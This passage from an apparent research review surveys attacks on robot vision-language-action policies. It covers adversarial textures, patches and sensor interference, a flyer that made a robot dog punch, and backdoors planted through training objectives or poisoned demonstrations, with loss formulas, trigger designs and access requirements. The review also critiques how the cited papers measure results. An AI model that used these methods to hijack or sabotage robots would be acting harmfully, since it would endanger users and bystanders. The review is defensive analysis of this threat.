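At each update, they start the gripper from several positions where the policy would normally succeed, let it move for ten steps, and compute how each texture colour affected the actions. The camera views therefore come from movements that the texture causes. They begin with distant views, up to 80 cm away, and end with close ones, because a distant camera can make out only large areas of colour. In simulation, the policy failed 82% of the time with this order, compared with 75% when they mixed all distances and 69% when they started close up.

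The tests on the Fetch robot used a cube and a cylinder in two scenes, with 30 trials for each combination. The robot went to the adversarial object in 50% to 73% of trials, compared with 72% to 76% in simulation. The paper reports no trials with an ordinary object in the same place, so some of these errors might have happened without the attack.

Tex3D, from April 2026, applies the idea to VLAs by changing the surface of the object that the robot has to handle. The first difficulty is that LIBERO's simulator, MuJoCo, provides no gradients for an object's appearance. Chen and colleagues therefore draw the object separately in a renderer that does, match its position and lighting to the scene, and combine the images:

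O(T) = m · x_object(T) + (1 − m) · x_scene

Here m is 1 at pixels where the object is visible and 0 elsewhere. Combining the images changed OpenVLA's clean failure rate by at most 1.2 percentage points. The attacker then maximises

Σₜ wₜ · (1/M) Σₘ ‖ f(Oₜ,ₘ(T), ℓ) − a\*ₜ,ₘ ‖

where f is the policy, ℓ the instruction, M the number of views sampled at each moment t, and a\* the action for the same view with the ordinary texture. The weight wₜ is larger when the image's features are changing quickly. In one example, the moment of grasping had 4.5 times the weight of the start. These weights raised OpenVLA's simulated failure rate from 82.1%, with equal weights, to 88.1%. To keep the pattern smooth, Chen and colleagues optimise colours only at the corners of the object's surface mesh and blend them in between.

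The table shows average failure rates in simulation.

| Model | Ordinary object | Random noise on object | Tex3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 76.0% |
| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 71.8% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 69.3% |

The results with random textures show that the models did not fail merely because they could not recognise a recoloured object. The adversarial textures also transferred between models better than many of the patches in earlier tests. One made on OpenVLA caused π0 to fail in 35% to 44% of trials, depending on the suite. This fits the transfer tests, where patches close to the target object worked well across different model designs.

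The 96.7% failure rate in the paper's abstract also comes from simulation and is the highest for any model and suite. On a real Franka arm with 3D-printed objects and 100 trials per task, the failure rate was about 67%, well above the 41% to 57% for flat patches. The main text doesn't give the model used on the arm or its failure rate with ordinary printed objects, so it is unclear how much of the 67% the texture caused.

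### A textured ball on a two-armed robot

An adversarial object doesn't have to be part of the task. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a patterned ball, 6 cm across, in the workspace of a two-armed Aloha robot with three cameras. They attacked π0 and RDT. RDT generates actions by diffusion, a denoising process related to flow matching.

They did not use either model's gradients. In the simulator, they changed every colour value in the texture P slightly up or down at random, ran the task with that change and with its opposite, and estimated the direction from the two losses:

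g = [ L(P + cΔ) − L(P − cΔ) ] / 2c · Δ

Each entry of Δ is +1 or −1, and c is the size of the change. Two runs give a rough gradient for all 49,152 colour values. The loss rewards task failure, deviation from the normal path and abrupt changes of direction. Optimisation took about a week on one graphics processor.

In simulation, the ball lowered success rates over 13 tasks by 32.3 percentage points for RDT and 39.9 for π0 in tidy scenes. In cluttered scenes, it lowered both models' success rates from only about a third to about 2%.

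Yang and colleagues then ran five of the tasks on the real robot. RDT's average success fell from 43.2% to 17.6%, and π0's from 60.2% to 28.4%, which are relative drops of 59% and 53%. They write that success "dropped by 81.4% and 82.2%", but their results show that these percentages are the drop on the real robot divided by the drop in simulation. For example, RDT's success at grabbing a roller fell by 32 points on the robot and by 39 in the tidy simulated scene, and 32/39 is 82.1%. Averaging these ratios over the five tasks gives exactly 81.4% for RDT and 82.2% for π0.

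The ratio is misleading even as a measure of how well the attack works outside simulation, because the real robot also succeeded less often than the simulated one without the ball. On the same five tasks in simulation, the ball reduced RDT's successes by 54% and π0's by 51%, relative to runs without it. The relative reduction was slightly larger on the real robot.

The results need repeating before anyone relies on them. Yang and colleagues don't state the number of physical trials, and they report no test with a plain ball. The ten ratios for individual tasks are also surprisingly similar, all between 79% and 84%. If each success rate came from 100 trials, chance alone would typically move each ratio by 13 points or more.

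### Interfering with cameras and microphones

An attacker can also corrupt the sensors directly. Lu, Chen and colleagues tested eight kinds of interference in *Phantom Menace* (AAAI 2026). Lasers and projectors add light to the camera's image, electromagnetic signals disrupt image data on its way from the sensor, and ultrasound disturbs the motion sensor that steadies the picture. Ultrasound or lasers can also inject noise or false speech into a microphone. The attacker needs no access to the model and doesn't optimise a pattern against it, so these are not adversarial perturbations in the strict sense.

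The team first simulated the interference in LIBERO at three strengths, then attacked a Franka Panda arm with real equipment. The arm had two cameras and a microphone, and a speech-recognition program transcribed the audio. Each policy had learned a block-moving task from an hour of demonstrations. The table shows successes out of 10 on the real arm.

| Interference | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
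|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Laser blinding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projected light | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coloured stripes, electromagnetic | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Truncated image, electromagnetic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coloured stripes, laser | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Blur, ultrasound | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Noise in the microphone | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| False voice command | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Lu, Chen and colleagues see strong alignment between these results and the simulation, which holds for the false command but not for the attacks on π0's cameras. The false command, which told the robot to ignore its instruction and not move, stopped OpenVLA-OFT and had much less effect on π0 in both settings. Under the camera attacks, the simulation made π0 look much safer than it was. With the strongest projected light, π0 completed 77% to 98% of simulated trials, depending on the suite, but only 1 of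 10 on the real arm. With the most severe truncation, it completed 45% to 95% in simulation and none on the real arm. The small amount of training on the real task may have left the policy more fragile.

In the failures the team recorded, grippers opened and dropped objects, arms collided with their surroundings or grasped the wrong item, and some arms moved erratically.

### How the physical trials compare

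Every result in the table below comes from tests on physical robots, although several attackers optimised their patterns in simulation. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) also tests a printed patch on a PiPER arm, and Wang and colleagues ran physical trials too.

| Study | Attack | Robot and model | Trials per condition | Clean success | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2026), first task | Flat patch | ROKAE arm, OpenVLA | 50 | 72% | 12% |
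| The same, second task | Flat patch | ROKAE arm, OpenVLA | 50 | 58% | 8% |
| *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* | Flat patch | PiPER arm, model unclear | 100 | 72% | 23% |
| Wang, Xu and Li | Flat patch | WidowX AI, OpenVLA | 20 | 95% | 25% |
| Yang and colleagues | Patterned ball | Aloha, RDT | Not stated | 43.2% | 17.6% |
| The same | Patterned ball | Aloha, π0 | Not stated | 60.2% | 28.4% |
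| *Phantom Menace*, camera attacks | Sensor interference | Franka Panda, four VLAs | 10 per model and attack | 82.5% | 5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Textured object | Franka Panda, model unclear | 100 per task | Unclear | About 33% |
| Lee and colleagues | Textured object | Fetch, small network (not a VLA) | 30 | Not reported | 23–40% |

Results for flat patches depend heavily on the set-up. The ROKAE trials had the largest losses, at 83% and 86% of clean successes, but the conditions favoured the attacker because the patch was 18 cm square and a rigid support kept it facing a fixed overhead camera. In the earlier UR10e experiment with the same model, the attack succeeded in only about 43% of 100 trials.

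The ROKAE trials also lack a random patch for comparison, which matters because even a random patch did noticeable harm in the simulated tests by Liu and colleagues. The word "physical" in their paper's title can mislead, since its transfer figures come from simulated scenes. The evidence for DRIFT and for the images that freeze a robot also comes only from simulation.

### Public demonstrations and attacks in the field

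In June 2026, iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* reported that the security company VicOne had demonstrated an attack on a robot dog with a printed flyer at a conference in Taiwan. VicOne had trained a VLA to make the dog form a heart with its front legs when it saw a picture of a smiling woman and take up a fighting pose when it saw a boxer. The dog threw a punch when a researcher placed a conference flyer in front of the woman's picture. The flyer contained enlarged phrases about combat stance, combat readiness and detecting hostility.

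The flyer used readable words instead of an optimised pattern, so the attack resembles a false instruction that enters through the camera. The result shows that such an attack can work on one model, which belonged to a company that sells robot security. iThome doesn't report the number of attempts or mention a test with a neutral flyer, which would have shown whether the words mattered or whether covering part of the picture was enough.

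There is little evidence of attacks outside research and demonstrations. VicOne counts more than 20 public security incidents and vulnerability disclosures involving AI-driven machines over 18 months, but it doesn't separate attacks from reported flaws. The examples in iThome's article include a Bluetooth flaw that gives an intruder full control of Unitree robots and false satellite-navigation signals that affected more than 800 flights in India. The article lists only research publications for attacks on the AI model itself. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes three serious flaws in a robot dog, but these are ordinary software vulnerabilities.

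None of these examples involves someone using a patch, object or phrase to misdirect a VLA in everyday use. A vendor's list and one official notice are too narrow to show that no such attack has happened, and an operator could easily mistake one for an ordinary failed grasp.

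## How is a backdoor planted in a robot policy?

An attacker can plant a backdoor by training the policy themselves with a modified objective, or by slipping altered demonstrations into data that someone else will train on. Training the policy gives more control over the result, but altering the data requires much less access.

### BadVLA: moving the trigger's features

In *BadVLA* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhou, Tie and colleagues assume that the attacker trains models for paying customers. The attacker has the weights and controls the training procedure, but cannot change the architecture or interfere after delivery. The aim is to make the robot fail whenever the trigger is in view, and any kind of failure counts.

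The method trains the model's perception separately from the rest. In OpenVLA, the perception layer it changes is the projector, which links the vision encoders to the language model. Stage one trains only this layer, minimising

L_trig = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖f_θ(xᵢ) − f_ref(xᵢ)‖² − α · (1/N) Σᵢ ‖f_θ(T(xᵢ, δ)) − f_θ(xᵢ)‖²

Here xᵢ is an ordinary input, T(xᵢ, δ) is the same input with the trigger δ added, f_θ gives the features from the layer being trained, and f_ref gives those from a frozen copy of the original. The first term keeps the features of ordinary inputs close to their original values. The second term is subtracted, so the loss falls as the trigger moves the features further away, and α sets this term's weight. Before stage one, the trigger barely changed the features; the cosine similarity between features with and without it was 0.98, compared with 0.21 afterwards.

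Stage two freezes the projector and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations with the ordinary imitation loss. The language model therefore learns to act only on the features of clean images. When the trigger appears, the features are unlike any in its training, and the model outputs wrong actions, although the attacker never specified a wrong action. In the simulated trials, the arm started normally and then gradually drifted off its path.

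Zhou, Tie and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. The trigger had almost no effect without the separation term, and the robot failed every trial without stage two, even when no trigger was present. Stage one evidently damages ordinary behaviour despite the term meant to protect it, and stage two repairs the damage.

### What BadVLA's success rate measures

BadVLA's attack success rate combines two things, the harm the trigger does and how well the model works without it:

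ASR = min(1, (1 − S_trigger/B_trigger) × (S_clean/B_clean))

S is the success rate of the backdoored model and B is that of an unmodified one. With a block of pixels as the trigger on LIBERO-10, the unmodified model succeeded in 96.7% of trials with or without the block. The backdoored model succeeded in 95.0% of trials without the block and in none with it. The ASR is therefore (1 − 0/96.7) × (95.0/96.7) = 98.2%. It is below 100% only because the backdoored model did slightly worse than the unmodified one when the block was absent.

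The formula can give a destructive trigger a low ASR. In the test without the term that protects ordinary features, the trigger caused every LIBERO-10 trial to fail, but the ASR was only 40.3% because clean success had dropped to 38.3%.

The table averages success rates over the four LIBERO suites for three triggers, all simulated.

| Trigger | Unmodified model, trigger in view | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger in view | ASR |
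|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel block | 97.1% | 95.9% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Red mug | 95.0% | 96.7% | 1.3% | 97.8% |
| Red stick | 95.9% | 95.0% | 1.3% | 96.1% |

The unmodified model performed well with each of the three triggers present, so the mug and the stick did not cause failures simply by being in the way. On three tasks in SimplerEnv, another simulator, a backdoored SpatialVLA succeeded in 70% of trials without the trigger and in none with it.

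The backdoor still worked when the camera image was corrupted. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 98.8% on unaltered images, 97.7% with heavy JPEG compression (quality 20), and 94.1% with the strongest random noise. Given the ASR formula, these figures imply that the trigger still caused every trial to fail under both disturbances, and that the ASR fell only because the model did slightly worse without the trigger.

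### Gaps in the BadVLA evidence

Zhou, Tie and colleagues do not state how many trials they ran. Most of their LIBERO results are multiples of 1/60, which suggests about 60 trials per suite, and their SimplerEnv results are multiples of 1/10. With 60 trials, a result of zero successes is still convincing, but a 1.7-point drop in performance without the trigger is a difference of only one trial. The tests therefore cannot show whether the backdoor lowers the model's ordinary performance by a few points, which is the kind of drop a customer would look for.

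It is also unclear which version of OpenVLA they attacked. Their unmodified model completed 96.7% of LIBERO-10 trials, but Kim and colleagues measured 53.7% for the original OpenVLA. The higher figure is typical of OpenVLA-OFT, so the results may be weak evidence about the original.

The two comparison methods are uninformative. One mixed triggered images with random action labels into the training data, and the other trained the model to make the largest possible errors when it saw the trigger. Both turned a working policy into one that failed every trial, even without a trigger, which suggests that the baselines were badly tuned. Later studies have planted backdoors through data alone without this loss of performance on clean tasks.

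The paper's conclusion lists RT-2 among the models tested, but the experiments covered only OpenVLA and SpatialVLA. The conclusion also links hidden backdoors to the models' lack of interpretability.

### Demonstrations that make the robot drop things

An attacker who cannot control training can still contribute data to it. In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) made a robot open its gripper this way while it was carrying an object. They first called the attack TabVLA, the name Li, Zhao and colleagues use in their benchmark. The benchmark also introduces BackdoorVLA, a backdoor for longer sequences of actions.

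The poisoned demonstrations show a red circle in the corner of the image, starting at a moment when the gripper is closed. From that moment, the attacker changes the gripper's label from "closed" to "open" for eight steps. The attacker changes eight labels because training cuts each recording into overlapping windows of eight actions, and changing a whole block keeps those windows consistent with one another.

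Xu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA on 432 recordings from LIBERO-Spatial. They counted an attack as successful if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds of simulated time after the trigger appeared. The table compares two triggers, a red circle and the word "carefully" added to the instruction.

| Recordings poisoned | ASR, red circle | ASR, trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (about 22) | 99.7% | 100% |
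| 1.25% (about 5) | 99.8% | 66.7% |
| 0.31% (1 or 2) | 98.7% | 31.2% |

The model kept about 99% of its clean success rate throughout, so one or two altered recordings were enough to plant a visual trigger. Results for the trigger word varied widely between three training runs, which the averages don't show. At 1.25%, the spread implies that the word worked nearly every time in two runs and almost never in the third.

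Altering the shape, size or opacity of DropVLA's circle trigger made no difference, but moving it to the centre of the image cut the attack success rate from 99.5% to 0.5%. BadVLA reportedly worked equally well with the trigger in several positions. However, its results list a separate clean success rate for each position, which suggests that a separate model was trained for each. If so, they don't show whether the backdoor still works when the trigger is moved after training.

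The trigger's position is a practical problem because an object's place in the image shifts as the robot or camera moves. Xu, Li and colleagues tested a blue cube as the trigger on a real Franka arm running π0-FAST. They poisoned 4% of the recordings, and the attack succeeded in 20% of 200 trials. They don't report how often the arm dropped objects when the cube was absent, so some of these successes may have been accidental drops.

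A poisoned dataset can also train a policy to make errors that are less obvious than dropping an object. The backdoor in *SilentDrift*, by Xu, Shang and colleagues, adds a small error to each movement in an action chunk. The model receives no new image until the chunk ends, so the errors accumulate before it can see their effect.

### An object with its own task

Data poisoning can also train a robot to carry out a complete task chosen by the attacker. In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used a box with a toxic-material label as the trigger. Human operators recorded demonstrations in simulation in which the robot picked up the box and put it on the right side of the table, but each recording kept its original instruction, such as to put the soup in the basket.

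These demonstrations made up 10% of the training data, or five or six for every 50 ordinary ones. The researchers measured separately whether the robot did nothing, tried to handle the box, or finished the attacker's task.

| Model | Clean success, backdoored | Tried the attacker's task | Finished the attacker's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.9% | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| OpenVLA | 79.6% | 37.2% | 58.4% |

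Both models almost always abandoned the user's task, but π0 was much better at completing the attacker's. OpenVLA's weaker general skill does not fully explain the gap, because on the Object suite it completed 92.9% of its ordinary tasks but only 63.1% of the attacker's. OpenVLA may need more than a handful of demonstrations to learn a new movement.

The attacker's control also depends on the object. In tests on OpenVLA, a knife was harder to grasp than a box of cookies, so the robot finished the task in only 25.6% of trials and tried but failed in another 59.0%. Even a failed attempt to pick up a knife could be more dangerous than successfully moving the box. In another test, shrinking the cookies to a thousandth of their volume did not weaken the attack if the training data showed them at that size, but models trained on one size usually ignored the others.

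Later work has reduced the number of poisoned demonstrations needed. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) poisoned only 1% of the data, and OpenVLA-OFT completed the attacker's multi-step task in 86.4% of trials, while clean success on LIBERO-Spatial was 95.2%. They first optimised the trigger object's texture, size and position against a frozen policy. This makes the trigger easier to learn but requires a model to optimise it on, unlike the attack by Zhou, Xiao and colleagues.

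### The arm's starting pose

A trigger doesn't have to be an object in the scene or words in the instruction. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, used a small shift in the robot's joint angles at the start of a task. They searched for the shift t that minimises

O(t) = λ₁f₁(t) + λ₂f₂(t) + λ₃‖t‖²

where f₁ is a surrogate model's error in learning the harmful behaviour, f₂ is its error on ordinary demonstrations, and the last term keeps the shift small enough to escape notice. The attacker then poisons 10% of the demonstrations by inserting this pose and reversing the sign of every action, so that a movement to the left becomes one to the right.

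Reversed actions worked better than random ones. In SmolVLA, a small open VLA, random actions reduced clean success to 69% to 79%, while it was about 90% to 92% with reversed actions. BadVLA's data-poisoning baseline also used random actions, which may explain part of its poor performance but not a fall to zero.

Guo, Jiang and colleagues tested five policies on a physical SO-101 arm. The robot failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of triggered trials, depending on the policy and task, while success without the trigger usually fell by only a few percentage points. These failure rates are much higher than DropVLA's 20%, and a joint angle is easier to reproduce than an object's appearance.

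There are several reasons to doubt these results. The researchers give no failure rate for an unmodified policy starting from the shifted pose, although an unfamiliar pose can cause failures without a backdoor. They describe 100 trials per task but report rates such as 98.3%, which a single set of 100 trials cannot produce. Some simulated results also contradict their definition of ASR as the share of triggered trials that fail. On LIBERO-Long, one backdoored policy had a clean success rate of 48.3% and an ASR of 45.7%, which by that definition means it succeeded more often with the trigger (54.3%) than without it.

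The OpenVLA result is also puzzling. The attack success rate was above 92% on every physical task, but the standard version of OpenVLA receives no joint angles, so either the tested version had an extra input or the trigger was partly visual. If it was partly visual, changes in camera position or lighting could affect it too.

### Redirecting the first denoising steps

An and colleagues, who presented FlowHijack at CVPR 2026, designed a backdoor for flow-matching models that alters the velocities v_θ they predict. Let A\* be the attacker's chunk, ε the starting noise and o⁺ an observation containing the trigger. The backdoor loss is

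L_BD = E ‖v_θ(τA\* + (1 − τ)ε, o⁺) − (A\* − ε)‖²,  0 ≤ τ ≤ 0.4

This is the ordinary flow-matching loss with the attacker's chunk in place of the demonstrated one, applied only to the first 40% of the path. The full objective gives this loss a weight of 0.05 and ordinary training a weight of 0.9. The remaining 0.05 goes to a term that keeps the size of the malicious velocities close to normal, so that the arm does not move suspiciously fast.

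The attacker's chunk can hold the arm in one pose or add a constant offset to its correct movement. The offset makes the robot narrowly miss its target, which looks like an ordinary mistake.

An and colleagues tested the attack on π0 with 10% of the demonstrations poisoned, and adapted BadVLA to π0 for comparison. They define the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of triggered trials that fail. The table shows the average ASR over the four LIBERO suites.

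| Trigger | BadVLA, adapted | FlowHijack, constant offset |
|---|---|---|
| Block of white pixels | 98.8% | 91.6% |
| State of an object, such as an upturned cup | 38.9% | 82.2% |
| Something in the background | 41.3% | 88.9% |

BadVLA and FlowHijack both worked with a conspicuous trigger, but BadVLA did much worse with natural-looking ones. An and colleagues suggest this is because BadVLA has to separate images that the vision-language model has learned to treat as similar, such as an upright cup and an upturned one. FlowHijack could tell the two apart, and on the Goal suite it caused failure in nearly every trial with the cup upturned but in only about 10% with the cup upright.

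Some of the attack success rates (ASRs) are hard to interpret. An and colleagues reported an ASR of 0% on LIBERO-10 after removing the backdoor loss, although the same model failed 15.6% of trials without a trigger. They may have excluded ordinary failures from the ASR, even though their stated definition includes them.

The proposed explanation that a small initial error grows along the rest of the path also needs more evidence. Training the backdoor on only the first 10% of the path gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 23.9%. The ASR rose to 57.4% at 20% of the path and reached 100% only at 40%. The loss also does not require the model to return to normal velocities after the trained portion while the trigger is still in view, so the backdoor may continue to influence later steps directly. Measuring the later velocities with the trigger removed partway through would separate this direct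 influence from the growth of the initial error.

The team used triggers on a real Franka arm such as a white bag in the background and a cup with its lid on. They describe consistent failures when the trigger was present but give no success rates.

### Does fine-tuning remove a backdoor?

Developers rarely use a downloaded VLA unchanged. If training it on their own clean demonstrations removed the backdoor, a poisoned checkpoint would be much less dangerous.

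Zhou, Tie and colleagues planted a BadVLA backdoor in models using one LIBERO suite, then fine-tuned them on each of the other three. Clean success averaged 91% across the 12 combinations. The reported ASRs ranged from 71.2% to 100%, but the formula again shows that the robot failed every triggered trial in all 12. The lower ASRs reflect weaker performance on the new tasks.

The description of the test omits whether this fine-tuning updated the projector, the layer where the backdoor was planted. If the projector stayed frozen, as in stage two, the new training could not remove the changed features, so the result is almost guaranteed. A developer who also trained the projector might remove the backdoor, or at least weaken it.

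In the other results, further training on clean data partly removed the backdoor. After 10,000 more steps, FlowHijack's attack success rate fell from 100% to 67.7% on Goal and from 73.3% to 55.6% on Spatial. The starting-pose backdoor survived light fine-tuning but faded as training continued. Guo, Jiang and colleagues measured its persistence because they also propose using the backdoor as a watermark, which would let a dataset's owner test whether someone had trained on the data.

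An attacker can design a backdoor to survive later fine-tuning. Xu, Li and colleagues describe INFUSE, an attack that places the backdoor in parts of the model that fine-tuning changes little. Fine-tuning for a new task is therefore not a reliable way to remove a backdoor. However, BadVLA's results do not show that a backdoor would survive training of the whole network.

### Who has the necessary access?

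The attacks require different kinds of access, which affects how likely anyone is to use them.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Who could have that access |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | The weights and training procedure | A hired training provider, or someone who publishes a modified model |
| FlowHijack | The weights, loss and some training data | The same |
| DropVLA | As few as one or two demonstrations, and a visible trigger | A contributor to the fine-tuning data |
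| Goal-oriented backdoor | About 10% of the demonstrations, and an object in the scene | A dataset publisher or a worker who records demonstrations |
| State Backdoor | About 10% of the demonstrations, and the arm's starting pose | A maintenance technician who can also alter the data |

Anyone can download an open model such as OpenVLA or π0, add a backdoor and publish the result as an improved version. Persuading a developer to use it is harder. A hired training provider doesn't have this problem because the customer has already agreed to take the weights. The customer would probably test the model on ordinary tasks, where a backdoored model performs almost normally.

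Poisoning data requires less technical control, but the same percentage can mean very different numbers of recordings. Ten per cent of a LIBERO task's demonstrations is a handful, while ten per cent of the 970,000 episodes used to train OpenVLA would be 97,000. Even DropVLA's 0.31% would be about 3,000 of those episodes. These experiments poisoned small datasets for particular tasks, so they do not show whether a few recordings could affect a large pretraining dataset. The most realistic target is the small dataset that a company gathers to adapt a model to its own robot.

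Poisoned recordings may also be noticeable. A person watching the goal-oriented demonstrations would see the robot pick up the wrong object. DropVLA's recordings are harder to spot by eye, but a program could find the mismatch between images of a closed gripper and labels for opening it. The risk is greatest when a developer accepts outside data without checking the images or the labels.

State Backdoor is the least plausible attack for an outsider. Guo, Jiang and colleagues suggest that a technician could trigger it by resetting the arm during routine maintenance, but the technician must also have altered the training data. Someone with both kinds of access could often sabotage the robot more simply. The backdoor would mainly help them hide the cause, since a slightly shifted arm looks less suspicious than a strange object on the table.

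## How do backdoors and adversarial perturbations differ in practice?

An attacker does most of the work for a backdoor before the robot enters service, but starts from the finished model when using an adversarial perturbation. Most other differences between the two attacks follow from this.

| | Adversarial perturbation | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The final weights, a related public model or many queries, then the scene, the camera feed or the instruction | The training process or some of the training data, then a way to present the trigger |
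| Moment of attack | While the robot is running | Before deployment, with no effect until the trigger appears |
| What the attacker alters | The input | The weights, often by altering the data |
| Persistence | Ends when the patch or edited text is gone, and may fail after a model update | Stays in the weights and can survive further training |
| Control over the result | Usually any failure, sometimes a task the model already knows | Any failure, or a task the attacker has demonstrated |
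| Remedy | Remove or filter the input, or train the model to resist it | Check the data and the supplier, or retrain from trusted weights |

Researchers disagree about which kind of access is more realistic for an attacker. Tae and Lee consider access to training less practical than a sticker on the gripper, whereas *BadVLA* treats outsourced training as the more pressing danger. The answer depends on where the victim gets its model and data. A company that runs a published model unchanged gives a patch attacker all the gradients they need, while one that keeps its weights private but buys demonstrations from outside is more exposed to poisoning. A printed patch can also require knowledge of the site. The attacker in *TRAP* may first measure the camera's viewing geometry and how it reproduces colours.

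### Both threats on the same models

The most direct comparison is *AttackVLA* (November 2025), in which Li, Zhao and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-FAST. The table gives averages over the four LIBERO suites. BackdoorVLA is the team's own attack, designed to make the robot carry out a long action sequence the attacker has chosen.

| Attack | Kind | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-FAST |
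|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | Patch | Task fails | 100% | 39.5% | Not run |
| TMA | Patch | Task fails | 100% | 54.7% | 24.8% |
| FreezeVLA | Altered image | Arm stays still | 95.4% | 73.3% | 59.8% |
| BadVLA, pixel block | Backdoor | Task fails | 100% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| BadVLA, red mug | Backdoor | Task fails | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| BackdoorVLA | Backdoor | Robot carries out the chosen sequence | 75.4% | 51.6% | 48.2% |

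The three measures of success are not comparable, although patches appear to lose most of their effectiveness on the other two models while BadVLA appears to lose none. A policy that fails without an attack usually keeps moving, so a 60% rate of frozen arms is stronger evidence of an attack than a 60% rate of failed tasks. BackdoorVLA has the hardest target because the robot must reproduce one particular action sequence.

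### How many failures would have happened anyway?

For UADA, TMA and BadVLA, the benchmark uses the definition of ASR that includes the model's own failures. Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem when discussing BadVLA, but it affects the UADA and TMA patches even more.

The BackdoorVLA tests provide a rough baseline because they included runs of the backdoored models without the trigger. In those runs, SpatialVLA failed in 39.0% of trials, compared with 39.5% under the UADA patch, and π0-FAST failed in 24.5%, compared with 24.8% under the TMA patch. The patches may therefore have had no effect in these two cases.

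The baseline is imperfect because poisoned training may have made the models slightly worse than the ones the patches attacked. In tests by Han and colleagues, π0-FAST failed in only 14.5% of trials without a patch. With that rate as the baseline, TMA would account for about 10 percentage points.

Most of BadVLA's results remain strong after this correction. If π0-FAST fails in about a quarter of trials without a trigger and in 99% with one, the backdoor eliminates nearly all of its successes. The exception is SpatialVLA on LIBERO-10, where BadVLA scored 100% and TMA 99%. Backdoored versions of SpatialVLA completed only 14% to 23% of those tasks without a trigger, so roughly four in five of the failures could have happened without any attack.

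### Making the robot do a chosen task

To plant BackdoorVLA, the attacker alters 4% of the demonstrations. Each altered demonstration has a popcorn container in the scene, the word "\*magic\*" in its instruction, and a different sequence of actions in place of the correct one. Ordinary imitation training then teaches the model both behaviours. The attack's success rate differed widely between task suites. On OpenVLA, it was 100% on Object and 19.2% on LIBERO-10, whose tasks are longer and more varied. On π0-FAST, it was only 10% on Goal. The average for π0-FAST is uncertain because Li, Zhao and colleagues report 48% in their main results but 43% elsewhere for the same poisoning rate.

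Using both triggers worked less well than using the word alone. The average over the three models was 66.7% with the word, 46.2% with the object and 58.4% with both. The word's success seems to contradict An and colleagues, who rejected text triggers for FlowHijack because changing the wording had little effect on π0. For example, π0 still put the bowl on the plate when they deleted "bowl" from the instruction.

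However, they tested an unmodified model, and poisoned training can teach a model to react to a word it previously ignored. An input that barely affects the model is hard to exploit with a perturbation, but it can make a good backdoor trigger because it has little effect until the model is trained to respond to it.

Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that backdoors suit targeted attacks better than perturbations do, because training can teach the robot an action it could not perform before. Their simulated experiments don't test this, because the attacker's sequences came from the same benchmark as the ordinary tasks.

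Later work shows that an attacker can also redirect an unmodified model. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, searched for small text edits that make a robot complete a different task. The edited instruction must still read like the original and can't mention the attacker's goal. If the user wants the bowl on the stove and the attacker wants it on the plate, the attacker may write "staove" but not "plate".

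Like TRACO, the patch attack by Ye and colleagues, the search uses the model as its own teacher. At each camera image, it asks the model what it would do if someone openly told it to put the bowl on the plate. It keeps the edits that produce similar actions, runs the robot with the best ones, and adds the new images to the search. The researchers bound the error in the robot's final state by

‖s_K − s\*_K‖ ≤ L Σₖ α^(K−1−k) εₖ

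Here s_K is the robot's final state and s\*_K is the final state of a run that achieves the attacker's goal. The mismatch εₖ is the difference between the action the robot takes at step k and the action that would serve the attacker from the same state. L limits how much a change in action can alter the next state, and α limits how much an existing difference can grow in one step. If α is greater than 1, early mismatches can affect the final state most. The same reasoning applies to a backdoor, which reduces the mismatch by changing the policy's weights instead of the words in its instructions.

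The attack succeeded in more than 90% of trials on seven of nine model architectures. Puthumanaillam and colleagues count a trial as a success only if the robot completes the attacker's task and fails the user's, so this is evidence of real control. But both this method and TRACO require a model that can already do the attacker's task when openly told to. A perturbation of this kind can only trigger skills the robot already has, while a backdoor could in principle add a new one. The perturbation can still be dangerous if the existing skills include picking up a knife.

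### The Franka trials

Li, Zhao and colleagues also compared the threats on a Franka arm running π0-FAST, in 200 trials. A printed TMA patch had an ASR of 42.5%, and TabVLA, the backdoor that opens the gripper, reached 20%. BackdoorVLA made the robot carry out the attacker's sequence in 50% of trials, averaged over two versions with different target tasks. Without the trigger, the BackdoorVLA policies completed 60% of their ordinary tasks.

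That clean success rate makes the TMA result hard to interpret. If the model that faced the patch was about as reliable, it would have failed in about 40% of trials even without the patch. TMA also scored higher on the real arm than in simulation, which would be surprising if the patch caused most of the failures. In one trial the arm went out of control and hit a rubbish bin, so the patch may have had some effect, but the overall rate doesn't show how much.

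The BackdoorVLA result is more convincing because a robot is unlikely to carry out the attacker's whole task by accident. With the trigger, the robot completed the attacker's task almost as often as it completed the user's task without the trigger. The TabVLA figure is probably the same result as the 20% reported for DropVLA, since the robot, model, trigger and number of trials all match.

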